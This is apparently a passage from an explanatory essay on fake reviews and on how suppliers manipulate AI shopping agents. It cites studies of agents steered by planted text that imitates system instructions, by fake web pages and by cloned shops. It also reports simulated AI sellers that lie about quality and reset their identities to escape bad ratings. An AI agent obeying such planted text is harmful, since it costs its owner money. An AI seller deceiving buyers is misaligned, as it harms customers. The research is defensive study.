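They expected the most faking from independent hotels whose owners had only one property, because a chain has a brand to protect and a scandal at one of its hotels can damage the others. They estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. The average hotel had 120 reviews there, 37 of them with five stars. They also estimate that a hotel next door to such an independent had about six more fake negative reviews than one with no near neighbour.

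TripAdvisor's users might like independent hotels more than Expedia's users do, which would explain the extra praise. The negative reviews are harder to explain this way, because guests have little reason to rate a hotel lower based on who owns the one next door.

Luca and Zervas, in a 2016 study that He and colleagues cite, used reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as a rough measure of faking. Filtered reviews were more common for independent restaurants, those with low ratings and those with more close competitors. A screener should therefore be more careful with a small supplier that has many rivals, though most such suppliers may well be honest. These suppliers also depend most on reviews, since they have no famous brand.

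Sellers on Amazon got around the purchase requirement by refunding reviewers. The requirement still made each fake review more expensive and kept out people who could only supply text. It is probably more effective against fake negative reviews, which He et al. consider unlikely on Amazon because a seller would have to pay a rival's full price and then share the benefit with every other competitor.

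### When almost every rating is good

Even genuine ratings can be too generous to help buyers tell sellers apart. Resnick and colleagues cite data in which about half of eBay's buyers left a rating, but only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative. They suggest that people leave praise much as they say thank you. On Amazon, four fifths of the products competing with those in the fake-review study had at least four stars.

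Suppose a careful seller disappoints 1% of its buyers and a careless one 5%, and that a screener initially thinks both types equally likely. If every disappointed buyer complains, a seller with 20 sales and no complaints has a 70% chance of being careful. If politeness keeps four in five disappointed buyers from complaining, that chance falls to 54%, so careless sellers are hard to detect even when nobody cheats.

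A platform may also inflate ratings. The US Federal Trade Commission charged that the review site Sitejabber artificially raised average ratings and review counts by presenting ratings from customers who had not experienced a product as the views of customers who had. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, one business on the site would have averaged 2.19 stars without its reviews from surveys.

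How a platform presents ratings also matters. Resnick and colleagues report that Cabral and Hortacsu found the percentage of negative ratings affected prices on eBay only after the site began to display it in 2003. An AI screener could calculate such figures itself if the platform gave it access to the individual ratings.

### Reviews that language models write

Language models can now write a convincing review for almost nothing, but the text was never the main expense of a fake review on Amazon. In the example above, the seller of a product that costs $15 to make spends $19.40 on a fake review even if the reviewer writes it for free. Cheap text probably matters more on sites where anyone can post, because fakers there pay for little besides the writing and the accounts.

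Language models also make it harder to detect fake reviews from their wording. In 2011, Ott and colleagues hired people to invent hotel reviews and found that real reviews were more specific about the layout of rooms and buildings. Mayzlin and colleagues objected that the hired writers had never seen the hotels, whereas an employee who faked a review would know the layout. A language model could take the same details from the hotel's website or from genuine reviews. It is harder for a model to fake evidence from outside the text, such as payment records, the age of an account and whether five-star ratings arrived in a sudden burst.

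A 2024 FTC order banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from generating customer reviews. The FTC reversed its position in December 2025. According to LexBlog, it concluded that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

### The American rule against fake reviews

Businesses that use fake reviews face stricter rules. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has banned them from writing, buying or selling fake reviews and from offering rewards on condition that a review is positive or negative. As National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) explains, the rule also bans undisclosed reviews by a firm's own staff, review sites falsely presented as independent, the sale of fake followers, and hiding bad reviews while claiming to show most or all reviews. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

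If a fake review earns a seller $20, a penalty of about $53,000 should deter it as long as the chance of paying is above about one in 2,650. But enforcement began slowly. DLA Piper (2025) reports that by late December 2025, the FTC had sent ten warning letters and alleged a breach of its fake-review rule in one case, which was mainly about false claims of earnings.

Several cases followed in 2026. In April, the FTC accused the makers of TruHeight, a supplement they said helped children grow taller, of relying on reviews by their own employees and vendors, and by customers offered free products or discounts for five stars, according to the agency's announcement of the final settlement. In May, the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, accusing it of advertising local repair firms that did not exist and posting five-star reviews for them. In October, a court halted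 the business of Digital Forensics Corporation over allegations that included deceptive reviews, Newsroom America reported.

These are few cases compared with the hundreds of requests a day that He and colleagues saw in each Facebook group. Many sellers are also hard for American courts to reach. The researchers found trademark records for the sellers of about 70% of the products they studied, and 84% of those products came from sellers in China. A foreign seller may have more to fear from losing its Amazon account than from an American fine.

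### How AI buyers respond to ratings

An AI agent that shops for its owner usually sees a product's rating before anything else about its quality. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested how agents use ratings in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, with a mock shop that showed eight products on one page. In one test the products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. An agent choosing at random would miss the better-rated one 87.5% of the time. GPT-4o missed it in 71.7% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in about 16%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Mistakes were rarer when the ratings differed more.

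These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but that would not protect them from bought reviews. For products on Amazon, He and colleagues estimate that recruiting reviewers raised the average rating of new reviews by about 0.11 stars in the first two weeks. The overall rating that Amazon displays moved less, because it includes older reviews. Still, if the products otherwise look the same, an agent that always favors the higher rating, even by a tenth of a star, will always choose the seller who bought that advantage.

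In a second set of experiments, Allouah and colleagues randomly changed products' positions, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Higher ratings and more reviews made all three models tested more likely to choose a product, though by different amounts. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it, compared with about 2.8 times for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A seller's fake reviews could therefore influence an agent both by raising a product's rating and by helping it appear higher in search results.

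People seem to be less easily swayed than AI agents. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ABxLab, a system that alters a web page before an agent sees it. They varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive messages in more than 80,000 experiments with 17 agents. The agents responded far more strongly to all of these changes than human shoppers did, and tended to follow simple rules. Lerman and Dover found a similar difference when models and people judged descriptions of someone's character.

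The agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop could not open product pages, so they could not look for signs of fraud. An agent with access to the reviews could compare recent ratings with older ones, give less weight to a sudden burst of praise and read every one-star review, which few human shoppers have time to do. But its owner would have to tell it to do this, or its developer would have to train it to, since the agents in these experiments mostly accepted the ratings they were shown.

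### What customers can learn about a firm's values

Customers can warn each other about sellers who lack values that affect customers, such as honesty about a faulty batch of varnish, but only if they discover the deception. When a repairer overcharges, as the selfish sellers in Erlei and Meub's markets did, the customer can still get a working product and may well leave a five-star review.

A good record also does not show why a supplier behaved well. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9, a supplier that cares only about profit treats its customers the same way an honest one would. They behave differently once the supplier is about to close or can cheat without any customer noticing. A buyer most needs to know a supplier's values in these situations, and past ratings are least informative about them.

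Customers see even less of how a firm treats other people. Someone who buys a shirt can judge the stitching and the delivery, but not the factory's fire exits. According to Newsroom America, the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including that it had suppressed negative reviews and misled customers about its supply chains. Shoppers would have learned more about the clothes and the service from the suppressed reviews, but probably little about the supply chains.

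Workers and neighbours know more about these matters, and a screener could look for what they have said. But an employer has more power over its staff than a seller has over strangers on Facebook. If a firm can get employees to praise a supplement, as the FTC alleged of TruHeight, it can probably get them to praise their working conditions. A furniture maker's agent that wants to know about safety at a varnish factory would do better to ask a former employee, or an inspector the factory does not pay.

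## Web pages and shops made to persuade AI readers

An agent looking for outside evidence about a supplier can search the open web for news articles, blog posts and directory entries, as well as checking platform ratings. It can read far more of these pages than a human buyer would, but the supplier, or somebody it pays, may have written many of them.

### When ten pages are really one report

An AI agent usually first turns its question into several search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The agent opens some of them and picks out passages that look relevant, and a language model combines these into a summary. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A supplier can influence the result by publishing more pages, making them rank higher, or phrasing them so that a model is likely to use them.

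The summary can also hide that its sources share an author. "Several sources praise the firm's candour" could describe ten customers who wrote separately or one marketing agency that wrote ten articles. The summary may leave out repeated phrases that would have revealed the agency.

A buyer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much this matters, multiplying the odds that a supplier is candid by how many times more likely the evidence is for a candid supplier than for an evasive one. In the earlier break-even example, 40% of candidates were real matches (odds of 2 to 3), and accepting one was worthwhile only if its chance of being a match was above 60%. Suppose an honest outside report praises a candid supplier 80% of the time and an evasive one 40% of the time. One favourable report doubles the odds to 4 to 3, a chance of 57%, so the buyer should still refuse. Ten independent favourable reports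 double the odds ten times and raise the chance to 99.9%, but ten copies of one report leave it at 57% because the copies add no new evidence.

An agent rarely knows which of these cases it is in. The table shows the chance that the supplier is candid after ten favourable reports, given the agent's prior probability that the reports would be independent. In the last column, candid and evasive suppliers are equally likely to have written the reports themselves.

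| Chance that the reports are independent | If not, all ten copy one honest report | If not, the supplier wrote all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 95% | 88% |
| 90% | 75% | 57% |
| 50% | 60% | 42% |
| 0% | 57% | 40% |

If there is a one-in-ten chance that the supplier wrote them all, ten glowing reports are no stronger evidence than one report known to be genuine. This small suspicion has such a large effect because honest reporters seldom all agree. Even a candid supplier would get ten favourable reports out of ten only 11% of the time, whereas reports written by the supplier would always agree.

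A mixed set of reports can therefore be more convincing. If copies never disagree, eight favourable reports and two critical ones put the chance at 95%, no matter how suspicious the agent was at first. A mimic that knew this could plant a few mild criticisms.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Copies used to be fairly easy to spot because they shared their wording. Language models can now write ten differently worded articles that make the same claim, and they already produce or edit a large part of the web.

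The most careful estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Among pages with at least 500 characters of main text, it estimates that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

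Programs that detect AI text make mistakes in both directions, so the share of pages they flag is not the true share. If a detector catches 74% of AI pages and wrongly flags 2% of the others, and it flags 20% of all pages, the true share is

(0.20 − 0.02) / (0.74 − 0.02) = 25%.

Those numbers are invented, but Visokay and colleagues made a more elaborate correction of this kind, using two detectors. They estimated the false alarm rate largely from pages archived before 2022, when there was little AI text, and the miss rate from texts of known origin. Their interval allows for uncertainty about both rates, but the estimate still depends partly on how closely the test texts resemble what people publish now.

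Estimates for new pages are higher. Pew Research Center (2026) ran one detector on 490,000 English-language pages, also from Common Crawl. It found signs of AI authorship on about 10% of the pages sampled in July 2026, but on 35% of those dated after ChatGPT's release (Search Engine Journal, *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports*). Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about half of new articles are mainly AI-generated, and finds that this share has hardly changed since early 2025.

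Pew's 10% is far below the 33% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages. Both used the same open detector, so the gap probably comes from what each counted as AI text and from the correction for errors, which only Visokay and colleagues made. For a buyer, where the text appears matters more than the exact figure. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and local organisations. An agent would find most of the web's information about a small varnish maker on these less-linked sites.

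AI systems also cite a lot of AI-generated text. *RAG Collapse* (2026) classified 38.9% of the references that ChatGPT gave in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% of those it gave in June. None of these figures measures how common mimicry is, since a page written with AI help can be true, but different wording is no longer good evidence that pages have different authors.

### Writing for machines instead of people

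A 2024 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" for changing a page so that AI systems show more of it in their answers. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-written text, cites the paper, which reported visibility gains of up to 40%. The 2024 paper tested early systems, and a page can be prominent in an answer without persuading a buyer.

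*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* describes a test of newer systems by Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs invented a brand, gave it an official FAQ page, and planted a false "investigation" of it on Medium, where anyone can publish. Gemini, Grok, Perplexity, Copilot and Google's AI Mode all relied on the article over the official page and repeated the article's false claims about the brand's founder and location. Another system made nothing up, but it never used the brand's website.

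Preferring an outsider's account to a company's own is usually sensible, and a buyer worried about mimicry would want it. The test shows how easily a company can pose as an outsider and how a rival could damage an honest supplier. An invented brand is an easy target because nobody else has written about it, and a new supplier is in much the same position. A well-known company would be harder to misrepresent.

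One false web page can be enough to mislead a chatbot about an obscure topic. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users he was a champion hot-dog eater, a claim he had made up. A small supplier's treatment of its workers may be just as obscure, so a false page about it could mislead an AI agent in the same way.

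Ordinary sales tricks are less dependable. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotional devices on four AI models. Only product ratings consistently influenced the models in much the same way as they influence people. Crossed-out prices and warnings of scarce stock had inconsistent or even negative effects. But a seller can use AI to find out what works. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a seller's agent made small changes to product descriptions to suit AI buyers, and some products gained substantial market share as a result.

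These experiments concern facts about a brand or the appeal of a product. A claim about values should be at least as easy to plant, because few pages will contradict it. For example, a company register may show that a founder was invented, but it won't show whether a founder cares about safety.

### Shops that copy a whole company

Some sellers copy another company's entire identity. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported on 26 November that scammers were using AI to copy real shops convincingly, and that AI shopping agents often could not tell the difference. Spokeo, a data company, had found 65 shops imitating 60 brands by mid-November, according to Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026). A scammer can now build such a shop in hours instead of days or weeks. Charles Henderson of the security firm Coalfire says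 on a University of Virginia page that the scam is the same but cheaper to run on a broader scale.

Fake shops copy a real brand's logo, pictures and marketing language. If the real company promises fair wages, the fake shop can make the same promise word for word, and an agent that compares the text with its owner's values will rate the two shops equally. The agent therefore has to establish who it is dealing with before it compares values.

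In September 2026, Podqi, a firm that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands and collected 6,795 answers, Antipov (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*. Podqi counted how often the chatbots sent shoppers to shops posing as a brand, suspected sellers of counterfeits, or abandoned addresses that a scammer could take over.

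| Chatbot | Answers containing a risky site |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 8% |
| Gemini | 4% |
| All three | About 9% |

The chatbots recommended the site in 57% of these answers, mentioned it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. About one in 20 of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. In one such answer, Perplexity called an unrelated shop the official site of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

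The risk was greatest for questions about international delivery and regional shops, where 16% of answers contained a risky site. The chatbots sometimes invented regional sites for brands that had none. Risky links were about twice as common for small brands as for well-known ones, so imitators are a greater threat to honest small suppliers. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* fits this pattern. The security firm found malicious links in only 1.7% of responses to questions about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands, although it looked for a narrower kind of threat.

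Podqi, which sells protection against fake shops, wrote the questions itself instead of following real purchases, so its figures do not show how many people lost money. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two test rounds. Focal News reports a higher figure from Podqi, more than 18% of answers, which may come from a broader count.

An AI can find a warning and still give it too little weight. The security firm F-Secure gave ChatGPT a description of a sweater from a fraudulent boutique's advertisement. ChatGPT found the shop and repeated its story of a 70% retirement sale with only six sweaters left. It also mentioned some negative reviews and suggested paying by credit card. The reviews were probably the only evidence that the boutique had not written, but ChatGPT responded to them with only a mild caution.

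### The fake-deal test

An agent that completes the purchase itself can lose its owner's money before anyone reads a warning. Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, sent nine AI models on 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. The models bought what he calls an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus was the only one that never did.

If each model made 684 trips, the other eight bought the fake deal about 42% of the time on average. If every trip offered the deal and the attempts were independent, a model that never bought it in 684 trips would probably buy it less than 0.5% of the time. A difference that large on the same task would mean that an owner gains more from choosing the right model than from most of the instructions they could write.

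The result is a limited guide to how well a model would screen out mimics. A model can avoid every fake deal by refusing all bargains, so a full comparison would also need the share of genuine bargains that each model accepted. The deal was also meant to look fake, whereas a supplier's false statement of values is meant to look honest, and Claude Opus might do worse with such a statement.

Careless inspection may be part of the problem. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* that Wadi and Ma of McGill University tested eight models in a simulated shop where the agents could look up product details. The agents were less likely to find the lowest unit price when their instructions were vague and looking up details carried an artificial penalty. This fits Frank's model, in which more cheats survive when checking takes more effort. An owner can reduce the problem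 by telling the agent exactly what to verify and not penalising it for the extra steps.

### Evidence the supplier cannot write

An agent can partly protect itself by grouping related pages before it counts them. Articles that appeared in the same week, rely on the same press release or come from sites with the same owner should count as one report. But a careful mimic can vary the dates and owners as well as the wording. Sources that the supplier cannot write, such as court judgments, inspection reports and company registers, are safer.

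Visokay and colleagues estimate that 5.8% of pages on US government (.gov) addresses are machine-written, compared with 29.5% on .com addresses. An official record is better evidence because the supplier cannot publish, change or remove it. The lower share of machine-written text is not the reason, since an inspector may well use AI to write a report.

A register is mainly useful for establishing identity, as it can show which company is behind a trading name, how old that company is and who runs it. But a fake shop can display a real company's registration number, so the agent should ask the company whether the shop is its own, using contact details from the register rather than the shop's website.

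Inspections give better evidence of conduct, but only if they took place. Suppose that 40% of workshops are safe, that inspectors visit one workshop in ten each year, and that 5% of safe workshops and 80% of unsafe ones fail when inspected. If an agent finds no violation on a supplier's record for the past year, the chance that the supplier is safe rises only from 40% to 42%, because inspectors did not visit most unsafe workshops. If the agent finds that the supplier passed an inspection, the chance rises to 76%. An agent that searches only for penalties would treat these two suppliers alike.

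Court records can be more direct evidence of a firm's honesty, because a judgment may establish that the firm deceived its customers. However, many disputes end in private settlements, and a longer record may only reflect a larger business, as with the federal penalties that Raghunandan and Rajgopal compared.

A clean official record, like good ratings, does not show why a supplier behaved well. The reason matters if the buyer wants the supplier to go beyond the law, or plans to send work to a country where inspectors rarely visit.

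Second-hand reports about a good source can mislead an agent. A supplier can publish an article about an inspection that never happened, and an AI summary may repeat the result without checking the inspectorate's site. The furniture maker should tell its agent to open the original record, match the company's name and address, and treat any inspection it can't find there as an unverified claim by the supplier.

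## Simulated markets with ratings and with forfeitable deposits

Ratings, records and penalties keep sellers honest only if buyers act on them. Researchers have built simulated markets to test whether AI buyers do. In these markets, AI agents trade with each other, and some sellers misrepresent what they offer. The sellers' claims are about goods and services rather than values, but in several of these markets the sellers decide for themselves whether to lie.

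### False credentials and quick replies

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market built at Microsoft in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for businesses. In its larger version, 100 customers choose among 300 Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches a directory, asks some businesses about prices and amenities, receives proposals and pays for one. The purchase has value for the customer only if it meets every requirement.

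When the agents received the three best-matching businesses directly, the strongest models came close to the best possible outcome. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

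Bansal and colleagues then planted misleading text in some businesses' descriptions. Some of it claimed false credentials, such as a Michelin guide listing, or invented popularity, such as 50,000 satisfied customers. Other text warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants or imitated system instructions telling agents which business to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest fake instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to manipulate. False credentials and invented popularity won extra payments from the two small models.

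The stronger models' resistance is only limited reassurance, because these boasts were obvious and had little to do with what the customer wanted. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious lies by showing AI buyers two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini chose the dishonest listing at least 95% of the time. Their choice was understandable, since they could not check the features and the dishonest listing appeared to offer more. A false statement of values is more like an invented feature than a fake Michelin listing.

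In Magentic Marketplace, speed mattered more than any of the planted text. The first proposal to arrive won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third almost never won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times. The effect was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose a contractor, but the first proposal still won 4.5 times as often as the third. This favours mimics, because a supplier that checks its records before answering a safety question will reply later than one that makes up an answer. A buyer can remove the advantage by setting a deadline and comparing all the proposals that arrive in time.

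All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models, some of them newer, 3,600 choices between hotels. Five small open models picked the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered, while the other 23 responded to the hotels' features. But the test varied the order of a list that the model saw all at once, not the order in which offers arrived. In Magentic Marketplace, list order made little difference to the stronger models, yet they accepted the first proposal they received. Another newer test, *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), reports that AI shoppers strongly favour whatever comes first and respond to only some marketing cues.

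### A deposit behind each claim

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let sellers choose whether to lie about quality. Their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, has ten sellers and ten buyers trade for ten rounds, all running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. A high-quality item costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to a buyer. A low-quality item costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The platform sets these prices according to the advertised quality, and buyers discover the true quality only after paying.

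In one version of the market, buyers' ratings were the only safeguard. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit that a seller puts behind a claim and forfeits if the claim turns out to be false. The deposit for a claim of high quality was $8. A buyer who received a low-quality item instead could pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. These are the payoffs from each item sold:

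| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality honestly | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality honestly | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $6 | −$4 |
| Does the same with a warrant, and the buyer challenges | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share *p* of false claims that carry a warrant, each such claim earns the seller 6 − 8*p* on average. Honest high quality earns 4, so lying under warrant is less profitable when

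6 − 8*p* < 4, or *p* > 1/4.

It is therefore enough for buyers to challenge more than one in four lies. They have good reason to challenge more often than that, since a buyer who has seen the poor quality pays $1 to collect $8. Even an unsure buyer gains on average from a challenge if the chance of a lie is above one in eight.

The threshold of one in four compares single items, but a seller in this market also has a production budget of $18 a round, enough for four high-quality items or nine low-quality ones. If deposits don't use up the budget, nine false claims under warrant earn 54 − 72*p*, where *p* is the share of lies that buyers challenge, while four honest high-quality items earn 16. Honesty then earns more only if buyers challenge more than about 53% of the lies. When falsely described goods cost less to produce than honestly described ones, a dishonest seller can offer more of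 them, so the deposit or the rate of challenges must be higher to keep honesty more profitable.

These are averages from five runs of each version:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Honest high-quality sales | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality sales | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Counterfeit sales (low quality sold as high) | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
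| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

The mimicry rate, here the share of low-quality items that sellers passed off as high-quality, fell from 32% to 14%. But about 84% of buyers' extra gain came from an increase in honest sales of high-quality items. That increase also explains how sellers could earn more while lying less.

But the ratings-only market was not a fair test of ratings. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on sale, so sellers never lost business because of a bad rating. A seller that cared only about profit would have made nine cheap items every round and passed them all off as good. GPT-4o usually didn't, perhaps because its instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers. In a market where buyers avoided badly rated sellers, ratings alone might work better and warrants might add less.

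### Last rounds and new names

Lei and colleagues also interviewed the sellers in ratings-only markets every round, and the sellers kept no memory of the questions. When asked to imagine that the market was about to close and delete their reputations, all the sellers said they would switch to low quality. When told that past fraud had earned them many bad reviews, 63% said they would return under a new identity with a clean record.

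These were answers to hypothetical questions, and the second question described a seller with an obvious reason to reset its identity. In the simulation, however, sellers could reset their identities, and did so 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller over ten rounds.

A warrant does not depend on the seller's future in this way. A bad rating would barely hurt a seller that plans to leave tomorrow or come back under another name, but that seller still loses $8 today if a buyer proves that it lied. Someone else must hold the deposit before the sale, since a seller that has disappeared will not pay afterwards.

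### Lies without a warrant

Warrants were voluntary, so a seller could still advertise a low-quality item as high-quality without posting a deposit. If somebody bought the item, the seller earned the full $6, compared with $4 for an honest sale. Deposits therefore deter lying only if buyers are less likely to buy when a claim comes without one.

Suppose a buyer thinks that an unwarranted claim of high quality is true with probability *q*. The buyer gains 4 from the item if the claim is true and loses 4 if it is false, for an average gain of 8*q* − 4. Buying an item honestly advertised as low-quality always gains the buyer 1. The buyer should therefore prefer the low-quality item unless *q* is above 5/8.

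If all buyers reason this way, the market can separate honest sellers from liars. An honest seller gets its deposit back, so it has no reason to withhold one, and buyers can infer that a claim made without a deposit is probably false. They refuse to buy, and the seller loses the $2 it spent making the item. Lei and colleagues show that no buyer or seller then gains by behaving differently.

The inference is weaker if some honest sellers cannot afford the deposit. These sellers are like the unaudited suppliers in the earlier disclosure example, who stayed silent because they had nothing to publish.

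The GPT-4o buyers made no such distinction, since they bought everything. The remaining liars also seem to have avoided punishment, because the sellers' published profit of $1,625 is exactly what they would have earned if each of the 14 counterfeit sales had brought in the full $6, with no deposit forfeited. Either the false claims carried no warrant, or buyers did not challenge them, or the published totals leave out penalties.

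Lei and colleagues also tested sellers under economic pressure by posting a message in a channel where sellers could talk to each other. After a message about higher platform fees, sellers made 7.4 counterfeit sales per run with ratings only and none with warrants. After a message about an urgent debt, they made 9.6 with ratings only and 1.0 with warrants. Warrants made little difference after a message about a price war, when sellers made 9.8 counterfeit sales per run with ratings only and 8.0 with warrants.

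Lei and colleagues explain the failure by arguing that a price war narrows profit margins and so weakens the advantage of honesty. But prices in the simulation never changed, and sellers only received a message that competitors had cut theirs. Even a real price cut would not by itself change the one-in-four threshold, because a lie saves the seller $2 in production costs and puts $8 at risk whatever the price. The sellers may have just reacted to the wording. With five runs and such large variation between them, chance could also explain part of the pattern. Oddly, all three kinds of pressure produced far fewer lies in ratings-only markets than the 45.8 in the main comparison, where sellers could not talk to each other.

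### When the platform sees only complaints

A warrant needs someone who can establish that a claim was false. Yang and colleagues study a platform that cannot do this and receives only complaints, some of them mistaken. The sellers were four models from 2024 and 2025, which competed with other sellers and wrote listings for products from real brand catalogues. Yang and colleagues tried six instructions to be honest, but 43% to 93% of the features that the sellers added were still false, depending on the model, the wording and the competitive pressure.

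If the platform lowered a seller's rating for every complaint, it would also punish honest sellers for customers' mistakes. Yang and colleagues' penalty ignores complaints up to a tolerated rate *τ*. Above that rate, a seller with rating *r* (from 0 to 1) and complaint rate *D* loses

*c*(1 + *λr*)(*D* − *τ*),

where *c* sets the general severity and *λ* makes the penalty heavier for highly rated sellers. The heavier penalty compensates for customers' tendency to examine trusted sellers' claims less closely. With the value of *λ* that Yang and colleagues use, 3.6, a seller with a perfect rating loses 4.6 times as much as one with a rating near zero for the same excess of complaints.

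In the simulations, honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three other well-known rules. Dishonest sellers sold less as their ratings fell, which protected buyers.

The penalty by itself barely changed how much the sellers lied. They became more honest only when their software also gave them a short note after each fall in their rating, asking them to reconsider its possible cause. When the sellers remembered this lesson, the share of false features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the others. Explaining in every prompt how lies, ratings and sales were linked worked much less well. Lei and colleagues' sellers did respond to a penalty that their instructions explained, but they were also given worked examples of what a lie would earn or lose. A platform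 usually cannot add notes to other companies' software, so it may be able to make lying less profitable without making sellers more honest.

The rule also depends on misled customers noticing that something is wrong. Suppose that 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake and that the platform tolerates a complaint rate of 7.5%. If half of all misled customers complain, a seller can mislead 5.6% of its customers without penalty. If only 10% complain, it can mislead half of its customers, and if 7.5% or fewer complain, it can mislead all of them. A customer will probably complain if a "waterproof" jacket leaks, but can't tell from using a varnish that the factory that made it had locked fire exits. This kind of penalty would therefore do little against false claims about the treatment of workers.

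### Partners who meet again

Buyers without a platform to protect them could still stop dealing with sellers who cheat them. To test whether AI buyers do this, Erlei and Meub extended their markets for repairs and similar services from one encounter to 16 rounds. In some of these markets, buyers could recognise each seller and remember how their own earlier deals had turned out.

The buyers made little use of this memory. Sellers cut their prices in the first few rounds, and buyers then came back even to sellers who had left their problems unsolved. Under-treatment occurs when a seller supplies the cheap treatment for a big problem. When the sellers' instructions named no goal, being recognisable reduced under-treatment only from nearly 100% to 87%. Among sellers told to maximise their own payoff, it did not reduce under-treatment at all.

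| Sellers' instructions | Buyers' total gain, sellers unrecognisable | Buyers' total gain, sellers recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| No goal named | 103 | 184 |
| Maximise own payoff | 160 | 55 |

The four buyers would have earned a total of 102 by staying out of the market for all 16 rounds, much more than they earned when facing recognisable, selfish sellers.

Letting buyers see which treatment they had received did not reliably help either. In human versions of these markets, it raised the share of possible gains achieved from 13% to 34%. With AI sellers that had no stated goal, the share fell from 47% to 9%. The sellers' goals had a stronger and more consistent effect than any of these rules. Under-treatment stayed below 13% in every repeated market where sellers were told to care about fairness or the joint payoff.

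AI agents can form lasting partnerships when both sides have something to offer. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) simulates a market in which 25 agents, running on five models, hire one another for work such as data analysis. The hiring agent must pay at least half the agreed price and decides whether to pay the rest after inspecting the result. Over 24 rounds, agents hired partners they had worked for far more often than chance would predict. Agents that paid a larger share of the agreed price tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44), although richer agents may have found it easier to pay in full.

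Distrust of strangers also had a downside. When Liu and colleagues told agents which model their partners ran on, trade between different models fell sharply, with no clear gain in quality or wealth. When the researchers replaced the poorest agents much more often, the quality of work fell. Telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce disputes over payment.

Some of these disputes probably came from honest mistakes. Hiring agents underpaid for 14% of the work that met an objective standard, and they were especially poor at judging middling work. The same errors would weaken warrants if the buyer decided when a seller forfeited its deposit. In Lei and colleagues' market, honest sellers never forfeited their deposits. If they did so 14% of the time, an honest high-quality sale would earn an average of $4 − 0.14 × $8, or about $2.90, instead of $4. Buyers would then have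 to catch more than 39% of lies, instead of 25%, to make lying less profitable than honesty. A warrant therefore needs an impartial judge and a claim that is easy to judge.

### Insuring a promise of candour

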